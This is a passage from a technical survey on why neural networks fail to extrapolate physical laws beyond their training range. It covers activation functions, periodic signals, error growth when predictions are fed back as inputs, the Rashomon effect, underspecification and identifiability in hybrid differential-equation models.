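Every ReLU network eventually continues in a straight line, but in principle its last bend could lie far beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that training makes the line begin early. Their theorem is about a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. This is an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimal steps. For any direction v from the origin and any h > 0, the trained network f satisfies

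f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h as t → ∞,

where β_v is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε.

Real networks have finite width and often more layers, so the researchers also tested networks of many depths and widths, trained at many learning rates. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range, and the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

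They did extrapolate linear functions, and for these Xu and colleagues proved a positive result. If the target is β·x and the training range includes every direction from the origin, the same idealised network converges to the target everywhere as the examples accumulate. With carefully chosen inputs, 2d examples are enough for d inputs. For Hooke's law, which makes a spring's force proportional to its extension, that means measuring one stretch and one equal compression. The coverage of directions matters: errors were much larger when the training data held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign. (A network that had learned Hooke's law this way would also apply it to a spring stretched until it snapped.)

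The linear case is useful because a researcher can often rewrite a problem so that only a linear part remains to be learned. Xu and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which apply one small network to every pair of connected objects, to predict how bodies move under gravity. Given masses, positions and velocities, the networks did not extrapolate well to new masses and distances. The researchers then supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of the second times the vector to it, divided by the cube of the distance. Extrapolation improved, although the new inputs added no information. That expression is Newton's inverse-square law without its constant, so the researchers had supplied the law themselves, and the network only had to add up the pulls and scale them.

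A network can also extrapolate well if its activation function resembles the law. Two-layer networks with the activation function x² extrapolated quadratic targets well, but four-layer networks did not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial.

### Other activation functions

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks with 64 hidden neurons each on x² between −3 and 3, then tested them from −6 to 6. All three fitted the training range almost exactly. Outside it, the ReLU network continued in straight lines, and the sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These two values depend on which neurons are still active at each extreme and have no significance for x², which is 9 at both edges of the training range.

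The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU neuron is nearly flat on one side and nearly a straight line on the other, so one might expect the whole network to diverge on one side only. It diverged on both. A neuron with a positive input weight grows to the right and a neuron with a negative one grows to the left, and fitting a symmetric curve normally takes some of each. The simplest case is

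GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x erf(x/√2),

where erf, the error function, approaches 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The sum therefore grows like |x|. The trained network had 34 neurons with positive weights and 30 with negative ones, and its slopes far from the data were 5.50 and −5.93. At 200 and −200 it gave about 1,100 and 1,180, where x² is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks of various widths, 14 diverged on both sides. Between −6 and 6, though, the GELU network followed x² more closely than the other two did, so a short test outside the training range would have made it look like the best of the three.

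An example from civil engineering shows how much the choice of activation function can matter. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, modelled soil that settles under a load by 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) millimetres in t years. He trained three networks on 20 observations from the first two years, and all three fitted them to within 2 or 3 millimetres. For year ten, where the formula gives 99.3 millimetres, the ReLU network predicted about 290 and the tanh and sigmoid networks about 60. The formula gives 63 millimetres at year two, so the tanh and sigmoid networks predicted slightly less settlement than had already happened. After year two, the ReLU network's prediction rose by about 28 millimetres a year, although the ground was settling at only 18 millimetres a year at that point.

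### Periodic motion

No sigmoid or ReLU network can follow sin x forever, and this earlier example is part of a general result. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that as the input grows in any direction, a ReLU network of fixed depth and width approaches a linear function and a tanh network approaches a constant. The proof uses only the activation function's behaviour at large inputs, so it extends to smooth functions that behave like ReLU or tanh there.

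Their remedy was a new activation function called Snake, x + sin²(ax)/a, which rises steadily with a ripple. They proved that a wide enough Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous periodic function as closely as desired over the whole real line. They called this a "universal extrapolation theorem". Like the universal approximation theorem, it is an existence result. In their experiments, Snake networks continued a sine wave at the right frequency and predicted weekly temperatures on a Japanese island better than tanh and ReLU networks did.

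Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested Snake on a wider set of periodic signals and found that it consistently failed to extrapolate them, whether or not training could adjust the frequency a. Training often raised the frequencies and used the neurons as almost straight segments to join the data points. In the simplest test, one Snake neuron was trained on a signal produced by another with a = 1. The runs started with a between 0.7 and 1.3, and only a small minority found the right frequency. The rest settled in nearby local minima, where any small change to a increases the loss.

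Periodic extrapolation also needs a very accurate frequency. If the frequency is wrong by 0.1%, the prediction for a unit sine wave is off by at most about 0.013 over the first two periods, which noise could easily hide. After 500 periods the prediction is half a cycle off, so it has peaks where the real motion has troughs. Someone who already knows the period can avoid the problem by giving the network sin x and cos x as inputs. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that this turns extrapolation into interpolation.

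### Many inputs

It is harder to tell when a network is extrapolating if it has many inputs. Kumar gives the example of a network that predicts whether soil will liquefy in an earthquake from the strength of the shaking, the depth of the groundwater and other measurements. Each measurement at a new site may be ordinary while the combination is unlike any in the training data. Suppose the training data fill a ball. The points whose coordinates are each within the range already seen then form a cube that just encloses it. The ball fills 79% of the cube with two inputs, where the shapes are a circle and a square, but only about 0.25% with ten, so nearly all such points are outside the ball.

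Networks with many inputs may also fail differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated or noisy pictures. The predictions tended towards a constant, usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the biases determined the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network.

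This is consistent with the results of Xu and colleagues, because they moved inputs further out along a line, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of input without making it much larger. Rocha and colleagues add that many of these networks limit the size of their outputs or internal signals. They consider the drift to a constant more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than a runaway one. A forecasting network that behaved this way would underestimate a storm stronger than any in its training data.

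### Feeding predictions back

The falling-body network takes time as its input, so predicting further ahead always means leaving the training range. Many physical models instead take the present state and predict the state one step later. To predict further ahead, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The inputs may then stay inside the training range for a long time, but errors build up.

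Let Φ be the true one-step rule and f the network. Suppose that f is wrong by at most ε at each state it meets, and that one true step enlarges the difference between two states by a factor of at most L. If eₙ is the error after n steps, the next step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the old one by at most L:

eₙ₊₁ ≤ ε + L eₙ.

Starting from the exact state, this gives

eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

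The sum is n when L = 1 and (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. With ε = 0.0001, the bound allows the following errors:

| L | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1.2 | 0.019 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | about 2,200 |

All four rows start from the same one-step accuracy, so a test of single steps could not tell them apart.

A network can extrapolate free fall well in this form. Let s be the distance fallen and v the speed. Over 0.1 seconds, the true step adds 0.1v + 0.049 to s and 0.98 to v. Suppose a network's only error is to add 0.97 to v instead of 0.98. After 30 steps, or 3 seconds, its speed is 0.3 metres per second too low and its distance 0.44 metres too short. The network with ten straight pieces was 20.6 metres short at the same moment. The error is smaller here because the step is a straight-line function of s and v, which a ReLU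 network can represent exactly and continue correctly, whereas s is a curved function of time.

*Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) shows that if the starting state is wrong by δ, the bound gains a term Lⁿδ. This term remains even when ε is zero. Small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even a perfect copy of the law would diverge from the true path if it started from slightly wrong measurements. A failed long-range forecast is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the wrong law. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) reports that training on longer sequences of predictions reduced long-run errors but made one-step predictions somewhat less accurate, and that it cannot remove the exponential growth in a chaotic system.

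Chaos accounts for only part of the error. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, trained networks to predict single steps of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in a spatial pattern. When he fed each prediction back in as the next input, the errors from every network and training method he tried grew faster than the system's own chaos implied, typically at a few times the rate. The networks kept producing fine ripples that the true equation damps almost to nothing. He suggests handing the state to a conventional solver from time to time, which would restore the correct fine detail before the errors spread.

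### Does extrapolation require the mechanism?

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training data only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. Structural equivalence here means that the model's parts and operations correspond to the mechanism's and preserve its relations for every allowed input. They say this claim is "not a theorem". A fitted network would refute the claim, for example, if it matched a curved law exactly on new inputs chosen to make the network fail.

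The best evidence for their view is that how well a network extrapolates depends on what it can represent exactly. A ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval that includes the corner extrapolates with almost no error, because |x| consists of two straight pieces. Being able to represent the law isn't enough, since a network that has seen three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not produce the other 47. In another experiment, they trained networks on 1/r² in a plane. Networks designed to compute the distance r first stayed accurate in directions missing from the training data, with an average error of 0.046, compared with 0.049 in directions included in the data. At new distances, where these networks had to rely on a fitted curve, the error rose to 4.88. Ordinary ReLU networks had a lower error at those distances, 2.42, but the disagreement among them was only 0.09 times their error,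 so agreement between separately trained networks is poor evidence that they are right.

A planet on a perfectly circular orbit may be a counterexample to the criterion. A model of a point moving around a circle at constant speed predicts the planet's position exactly at all times, without any force or mass. Rocha and colleagues could reply that the criterion requires equivalence to the mechanism "as the problem presents it", and the problem only asked for position as a function of time. On that reading the criterion holds, but a model can satisfy it and still be unable to predict what would happen if the Sun lost half its mass. If "mechanism" means whatever determines the effects of such changes, the circle is a counterexample. The criterion also concerns exact prediction, and most predictions don't need to be exact. For example, the ten-piece model of the fall is less than 2% out at 1.1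 seconds.

In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) blame poor extrapolation on a lack of variety in the network's building blocks. They classify a function by the differential equation it satisfies. Sine and cosine both satisfy y″ + y = 0, so they count as the same structure, while an exponential satisfies a different equation. Their first proposition says that if every building block satisfies one common linear equation, some smooth function fits the data closely but lies far from every model in the family. This doesn't explain why ordinary networks extrapolate poorly, because they measure the distance on the interval that contains the data, where universal approximation rules out such a gap for ordinary networks. The proof also wrongly assumes that a very small correction can bring any function close to the data, but this step can be repaired. Their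 second proposition, that tanh and sigmoid networks approach constants exponentially fast, agrees with Ziyin and colleagues.

Their experiments are more encouraging. Combining subnetworks of different depths cut the mean squared extrapolation error from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh. Because the combined network still consists of sigmoids, it must eventually level off, so it can follow the sine wave for only a limited distance. Variety may well help in practice, but these small tests don't show that it is what separates networks from physical laws.

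A weaker goal than exactness is to limit how fast the error grows outside the training range. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) shows that if a function's slope never exceeds some limit, there is a ReLU network whose error outside the range is at most that limit times the distance from the range, plus the small error inside it. The network can achieve this by staying constant beyond the edge of the range. The guarantee covers the network constructed in the paper, and training may produce a different one.

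Smoother functions allow better guarantees, even from noisy data. *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (2018) studies functions whose power series converge everywhere and whose growth has a known limit. If the data have an error of ε, the extrapolation error at x is about ε^(γ(x)), where the exponent γ falls from nearly 1 close to the data to 0 at the end of the usable range. If ε is one millionth, the error is about one thousandth where γ is 1/2, and at the end of the range the data give no useful information. For a related class of functions, *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) found that once the samples are dense enough, adding more does not change the size of the extrapolation error.

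Suppose we know only that the falling body's speed stays below 29.4 metres per second for the first 3 seconds. If we keep predicting 4.9 metres after the first second, the prediction could be wrong by up to 58.8 metres at 3 seconds. If we know instead that the acceleration never exceeds 9.8 metres per second squared in either direction, and we predict that the body continues at the exact speed it reached at 1 second, the error is at most 4.9(t − 1)² metres. This is about 5 centimetres at 1.1 seconds and 19.6 metres at 3 seconds, and real free fall reaches this limit exactly. To guarantee a smaller error at 3 seconds, we would have to know that the acceleration stays close to 9.8 after the measurements stop, which measurements from the first second cannot establish.

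## Why the same data fit many different laws

Measurements from the first second of a body's fall fit the ordinary law, but they fit equally well a law in which the body stops accelerating after exactly one second and then continues at a constant speed. Nobody would believe the second law, but the reasons for rejecting it come from other experiments with falling bodies.

The data used to fit a network may not uniquely determine its weights, the function they compute, or the physical meaning of the function's parts.

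Networks with different weights often compute exactly the same function. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the output, so a layer of ten neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. These differences in weights are harmless here because all the versions make the same predictions everywhere. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) therefore examines whether data determine a learned function, not its weights.

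The other two cases matter more. In one, different functions agree on the data but disagree elsewhere, as the two laws of falling do. In the other, a single function has several physical interpretations. For example, we can work out the total force on an object from its motion, but not how much of that force comes from a spring and how much from a magnet.

### Laws that agree throughout the training range

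Suppose a law f fits the data, and let h be any function that is zero on the training range. Then f + h has the same training loss as f, and the same error on new test data from that range, because f(x) + h(x) = f(x) at every input there. In the falling example, h is zero up to 1 second and −4.9(t − 1)² afterwards. Because h is zero at every point in the range, unlike a polynomial that is zero only at the measured points, we cannot distinguish f from f + h by taking more measurements there.

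Requiring the law to be smooth does not single out one law. The function that is zero up to t = 1 second and exp(−1/(t − 1)) afterward has derivatives of every order, even at t = 1, so adding it to a smooth law gives another smooth law that matches the first until 1 second and then differs. Requiring the law to be analytic does work in principle. A function is analytic if it equals its own Taylor series near every point, as sines, exponentials and polynomials do. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so perfect measurements over any interval would determine an analytic law completely.

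Real measurements contain noise, though, and two analytic functions can be almost equal over the training range and then separate quickly. Between −π and π, sin x never differs by more than 0.007 from the first five terms of its Taylor series,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* makes this precise. It treats two laws as observationally equivalent to within ε if their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most ε. Suppose there are n measurements, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Then for any method of deciding between the laws, there is at least one of the two for which the chance of a correct decision is no more than

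Φ(√n ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If the two laws differ by 0.01 throughout the range, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are 100 measurements, the best method identifies the true law with probability Φ(0.5), or about 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The method is to subtract the lower law from every measurement and average the results. Averaging reduces the noise from 0.1 to 0.01. The average should be near 0 if the lower law is true and near 0.01 if the upper one is, so the natural cut-off is 0.005, which is only half a standard deviation from either value.

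More measurements help as long as the laws differ at all. With the same noise of 0.1, the limits are:

| Difference between the laws | 100 measurements | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 52% | 56% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Detecting a difference one tenth as large between two laws' predictions takes a hundred times as many measurements, and no number of measurements can detect a difference of zero. Held-out test data and cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, have the same limit because both use measurements from the same range. A few measurements just outside that range may distinguish the laws, since their predictions begin to differ there.

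Telling the two laws apart is usually harder in practice than the table suggests. Averaging reduces only random noise, so an instrument that always reads 0.01 too high would make the lower law look like the upper one however many readings it took. The calculation also assumes that the tester only has to choose between two laws already written down, whereas training a network involves choosing among an enormous number of functions.

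### Identical fits and different inputs

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* also reports experiments on how much the modeller's choices matter. The experiments used two networks of the same design, both trained on noise-free values of sin x between −π and π. One took x as input, and the other took sin x and cos x, known as Fourier features. Inside the training range, both had an error of 0.3%. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% with raw input and still 0.3% with Fourier features. The error is the mean absolute error divided by the mean size of the target, so a network that always output zero would score 100%, a lower error than the network with raw input had.

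The comparison is somewhat unfair because one of the second network's two inputs was already the answer. It is still useful because the fit inside the training range did not reveal the difference between the networks. The data had no noise, so a limit like the 69% one does not apply, and in principle the data were enough to distinguish the sine from its degree-nine polynomial. Outside the training range, the network with raw input followed neither function. When the researchers trained it on the polynomial instead, its error was 0.6% inside the range and 100.5% outside.

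They tried the same data on TimesFM, a forecasting network already trained on many other time series. Given values of the polynomial, it continued them as a sine wave. Its error was 9.5% measured against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that produced the data. With data from a sine, its error was only 8.9%, and the same behaviour would have looked like the discovery of a periodic law. TimesFM's inductive bias favoured a wave in both cases.

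Another pair of laws was x² and 4^(x−1). They agree exactly at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most 0.26 in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. With the researchers' noise of 0.2, about 25 measurements between 1 and 2 would be enough to pick the right formula 99% of the time by comparing the two directly. An ordinary network does not make this comparison, and when trained on noisy values of x², it had an error of 1.2% between 1 and 2 and 85.1% from 2 to 10.

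Researchers ran a test on real planets using Kepler's third law. The law is T = a^1.5 M^−0.5, where T is the period in years, a is the orbit's size in astronomical units (the Earth's distance from the Sun) and M is the star's mass in solar masses. They trained on 1,881 planets from NASA's Exoplanet Archive with orbits smaller than 0.5 units and tested on 481 planets with larger orbits. A network given a and M had an error of 6.9% inside the training range and 79.0% outside it.

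In logarithms, the law is linear, with log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M. SINDy is a method that searches for an equation with few terms. Given log a and log M, it had an error of only 2.1% on the larger orbits. Ordinary linear regression had an error of 3.8% and found exponents of 1.493 for a and −0.493 for M.

The researchers changed both the inputs and the kind of model, and both changes contributed to the drop in error from 79.0% to 2.1%. A network that received the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9%, so most of the improvement came from restricting the model to a simple formula in those logarithms. The low errors are also less impressive than they look, because astronomers often measure a planet's period and then use Kepler's third law to calculate the size of its orbit. Data produced this way obey the law by construction.

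Sometimes the network that fits better inside the training range is worse outside it. In a test with a target that was periodic in several inputs, the researchers gave a network sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. Its error inside the training range was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 it had with the correct frequency. Outside the range, its error was 0.258 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the correct one. When the target depended on four inputs together, supplying the right sines and cosines for only some of them gave larger errors outside the range than supplying none.

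Cross-validation did better but was not reliable. In 300 trials on sine data, the researchers used it to choose among Fourier features, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and raw input. It chose the Fourier features 81.3% of the time and wrongly chose a polynomial in the other 56 trials.

### Many good models at once

Statisticians knew about this problem well before the current interest in neural networks. Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. A problem's Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen family whose loss is within a small margin of the lowest possible.

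Such sets can be large even for simple equations. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 available variables for a prediction equation. As an illustration, Breiman wrote out three such equations with errors within 1% of each other. Together they use 14 variables, and only one variable appears in more than one equation, so which variables seem to matter depends on the equation. He also reported training a small neural network 100 times on the same data, each time from new random weights, and finding 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

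Breiman concluded that two statisticians could each fit a model that passes the standard checks and yet reach different conclusions about nature's mechanism. He recommended aiming for predictive accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. This is sensible advice for forecasting under familiar conditions, but it is less useful for finding the mechanism, because the models in a Rashomon set are about equally accurate, so accuracy gives little basis for choosing among them.

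D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the same difficulty in working systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good results on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people I changes at the rate

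I′ = βIS/N − I/D.

Here S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, N is the total population, β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a patient stays infectious. Early on, almost everybody can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine only this difference, not β and D separately.

For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 1.2 per day with D = 1 day. About 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the slower disease, and about 1.5% at the peak of the faster one. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits with identical early cases and peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Both fits used the correct form of the equations, so all the uncertainty came from the values of β and D. Observing how long individual patients stay infectious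 would resolve it, because that measures D directly.

The researchers then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a large, standard image-recognition network. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that controls the random choices in training. All 50 classified about 75.9% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

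If the training data had favoured a misleading feature of the images, all 50 networks should have failed in much the same way. They failed to different degrees, so the data cannot have fixed the relevant behaviour, and the random seed determined it. Physicists who train a single network on a set of measurements will not see this variation.

### One motion, several sets of forces

In the cases so far, the competing laws make different predictions under some conditions, and data from those conditions would show which law is correct. But in hybrid models, where a neural network represents the unknown terms of a differential equation, two models can predict the same motion in every possible case while describing different physics.

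Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, give the example of an oscillator with position X and velocity V:

X′ = V,
V′ = f(X) − kX − cV.

The modeller knows that there is a spring with some stiffness k and friction of some strength c, and uses a network for any remaining force f(X). If k = 4 and f = 0, the acceleration is −4X − cV. If k = 1 and f(X) = −3X, the acceleration is the same. The two oscillators move identically from every starting point, so a longer experiment or a wider training range would not show which value of k is correct. The friction c does not have this problem, because f depends only on position and cannot offset a change in a term that depends on velocity.

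The two descriptions do predict different results if someone alters the oscillator. If the spring is a metal coil and someone unhooks it, the first oscillator has no restoring force left, while the second still has −3X. Unhooking the coil, or measuring its stiffness separately on a bench, would show which description is right. A hybrid model fitted only to recordings of the complete oscillator cannot show this, even if it predicts the motion perfectly.

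The general result for one variable is just as simple. Take the equation X′ = f(X) + g(X; p), where f is an unknown function and g is a term of known form with an unknown parameter p. If f₁ and p₁ fit the data, choose any other value p₂ and set

f₂(X) = f₁(X) + g(X; p₁) − g(X; p₂).

Substituting f₂ and p₂ into the equation gives f₁(X) + g(X; p₁) again, so the motion is the same. The data determine the sum of the two terms and nothing about how to divide it. (Loman and colleagues prove a similar result for systems of several equations, which covers the oscillator.)

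They also consider neural ordinary differential equations, in which unknown functions make up the whole right-hand side of every equation. These functions are identifiable if and only if every variable is observed. Anyone who can measure all the variables without error also knows how fast they are changing, and the functions are those rates. But if one variable is hidden, adding 273.15 to it and adjusting the functions to match leaves every observable quantity unchanged, just as a model can work in kelvins or degrees Celsius.

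Together, these results imply that when all the variables are observed and a hybrid model's learned function can absorb every known term, the data determine only the complete right-hand side of the equation. A neural differential equation with no physics in it would have learned the same thing, so the hybrid model's spring term adds no physical knowledge, even though it appears to. This analysis assumes unlimited data without noise. With real data, the right-hand side is also uncertain in states the system has not visited.

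#### When a shared parameter helps

Uniqueness can return if the same unknown appears in two places. Loman and colleagues describe two substances that promote each other's production and decay at the same rate d:

X₁′ = f(X₂) − dX₁,
X₂′ = X₁ − dX₂.

Suppose that an experimenter can measure only X₂. The second equation gives X₁ = X₂′ + dX₂. Putting this into the first equation removes the hidden substance and leaves

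X₂″ + 2dX₂′ + d²X₂ = f(X₂).

The function f depends only on the value of X₂, so it cannot compensate for a change in the term 2dX₂′, which depends on how fast X₂ changes. That term determines d, and the rest of the equation then determines f.

Now let the two substances decay at different rates, c for the first and d for the second. The equation becomes

X₂″ + (c + d)X₂′ + cdX₂ = f(X₂),

and the data fix only the sum c + d and the combination f(X₂) − cdX₂. If c = 1 and d = 3 fit with some function f, then c = 2 and d = 2 fit equally well with f(X₂) + X₂. Knowing the starting amounts of both substances would remove the ambiguity. So would measuring X₁ instead of X₂, provided that f has no flat stretches and is not a straight line and that d is not zero.

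Loman and colleagues checked this with simulated data. When they measured X₁, their 25 best fits all recovered a function close to the true one. When they measured X₂, the fits matched the measurements just as well but produced a wide range of functions. These were roughly the true function plus a straight line, and the fits also gave wrong values for X₁.

Knowledge about special cases can have the same effect. In a model of predators and prey, let the prey X₁ grow at the rate αX₁ + f(X₁, X₂), where X₂ is the number of predators and f is the unknown effect of predation. If α were lowered by 1, X₁ would have to be added to f to keep the same growth rate. But f must be zero when there are no predators, and adding X₁ would break that condition. With this condition and a similar one for the predators, measurements of both species determine all the rates and functions.

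### The reply that networks prefer simple functions

Many researchers would say that lists of alternative laws are misleading, because training does not select among them at random. Networks tend to learn simple functions, and the laws of physics are simple, so a network that fits the data should usually come close to the right law.

There is good evidence that neural networks tend to favour simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) credits Valle-Pérez and colleagues with showing that the mapping from weights to functions favours those of low complexity. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found a similar preference in networks with random weights, before any training, using three measures of complexity: the frequencies in the function, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how far its inputs and outputs can be compressed. It depends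 on common components such as ReLU, and the researchers could build networks without this preference. Where the preference exists, it probably helps to explain why trained networks rarely have the tall bumps between measurements that worst-case theorems allow.

"Simple" may not mean the same thing for a network as for a physicist. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures complexity by total variation, which is how much a function's output rises and falls along a path. From −π to 3π, sin x completes two full cycles and has a total variation of 8. A curve that follows the sine as far as π and then stays at zero has a total variation of 4, so it is simpler by this measure. A physicist would call the sine simpler, because it has a short formula and no special point where its behaviour changes.

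The length of a formula depends on which functions and operations are allowed. If sine is allowed, sin x is shorter than its ninth-degree polynomial approximation. If only addition and multiplication are allowed, the polynomial is shorter, because it has five terms and sine needs infinitely many. The choice of variables matters too, since Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of its variables but not in the variables themselves.

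Teney and colleagues tested whether the usual bias toward simple functions always helps. They used an algorithm to design activation functions for particular tasks and compared them with ReLU. The new functions improved image classification only slightly. They were clearly better when the network had to give the digit in an image as a number rather than pick one of ten categories, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. This result is relevant to physics because most predictions there are numerical, although reading digits is very different from predicting forces.

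The theoretical support is also weaker than it first appears. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical theorems of statistical learning concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. If the class is not flexible enough to fit every possible set of data, a model from it that does well on the training data will probably do about as well on new data from the same source. Modern networks are so flexible that these theorems give no useful guarantee. Newer explanations of why networks do well on new data therefore appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training finds, but no theorem connects that simplicity with accuracy on new data. Even for less flexible models, the classical theorems would not cover extrapolation, because they assume that new data come from the same source as the training data.

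The preference for simple functions can still work despite this criticism, and in many tasks it plainly does. But its success depends on whether the network's kind of simplicity matches the problem, and that needs its own evidence.

The amount of data can also change which function counts as the best choice. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the total description consists of the model and the data given the model. It predicts that a network will move from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when the feature shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. Networks in its experiments followed that pattern. Suppose that a correction to a law takes 100 bits to describe and saves 0.01 bits per measurement. It becomes worthwhile after 10,000 measurements.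 If the shortcut predicts the training data just as well as the true law, the correction saves no bits and never becomes worthwhile, however much data of the same kind arrives.

One version of the argument is specific to physics. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) reports a suggestion that networks generalise because the problems people care about typically have Hamiltonians that are simple polynomials. A Hamiltonian gives a system's energy in terms of positions and momenta, and determines how the system moves. For a mass on a spring, the energy is p²/2m + kx²/2, where p is the momentum and m the mass, which is a simple polynomial. The energy of two bodies attracted by gravity contains 1/r, which is not a polynomial, although a polynomial can approximate it over a limited range of distances.

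The suggestion also gives more support to networks that learn energies or forces than to networks that learn an object's position as a function of time. Even a mass on a spring oscillates forever, and ReLU and tanh networks cannot reproduce an oscillation that never ends.

A simple formula can fit the data well without being the true law. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that large Rashomon sets (sets of models that fit about equally well) tend to contain simple models. If many complicated functions fit about equally well, a simpler function close to one of them is likely to fit nearly as well. Noise makes these sets larger, so a simple model is likely to fit noisy data well whether or not the true law is simple. The effect may be weaker in data with little noise, which are better for identifying a law. Rudin also points out that people mean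 different things by "simple". She includes any model small enough to write on an index card, while Breiman probably meant linear models and basic decision trees.

### Using definite knowledge instead

A modeller who knows something specific about an unknown function can build that knowledge into the network and rely less on a general preference for simplicity. Loman and Baker studied how much this helps in hybrid models of chemical and biological systems, and many of their results are encouraging.

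They start with a substance that promotes its own production at an unknown rate A(X) and decays at an unknown rate d, so that X′ = A(X) − dX. As with the oscillator, replacing d with another value d* and A(X) with A(X) + (d* − d)X changes nothing observable. But if production is known to level off at high concentrations, perhaps because a cell can make a protein only so fast, both the decay rate and the function become unique. This is because the added term (d* − d)X grows without limit unless d* = d. Knowing only that production never falls as X increases rules out every d* below the true value but allows those above it.

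The condition that removes the ambiguity has to come from knowledge of the chemistry. It concerns very high concentrations, which the measurements may not include.

A second model had four substances in a chain, each of which slows the production of the next. Loman and Baker simulated noisy measurements of only the last substance and tried to recover the function that describes the slowing. A network restricted only to non-negative outputs fitted the data but gave badly wrong values for the unmeasured substances. Requiring the function to decrease steadily improved the results. When they also required it to stay between known upper and lower limits, repeated fits gave nearly the same function, and the estimate of the decay rate was almost as precise as if they had known the function exactly. It was more precise than when they supplied the correct type of formula and estimated its constants.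 However, that fit did not use the limits, which were the true ones and which an experimenter would seldom know so precisely.

A learned function can also protect against a wrong assumption. In a simulated epidemic, the true infection rate did not follow the standard formula. A model that assumed this formula matched the recorded infections closely, but it predicted too large an outbreak and gave a precise but wrong estimate of how fast patients recover. When a network replaced the formula, the estimate was consistent with the true recovery rate and only slightly less precise than one based on the correct formula.

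Using a network added much more uncertainty in a model of an insect population with eggs, larvae and adults. Loman and Baker replaced the formula for the death rate of larvae with a network and fitted it to simulated counts of larvae and adults. The estimated death rate, the estimated egg-laying rate and the predicted number of eggs all became much less certain. They had already assumed that four other rates were known, because with all of them unknown even perfect data would not have given a unique answer.

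## What physics-informed networks add

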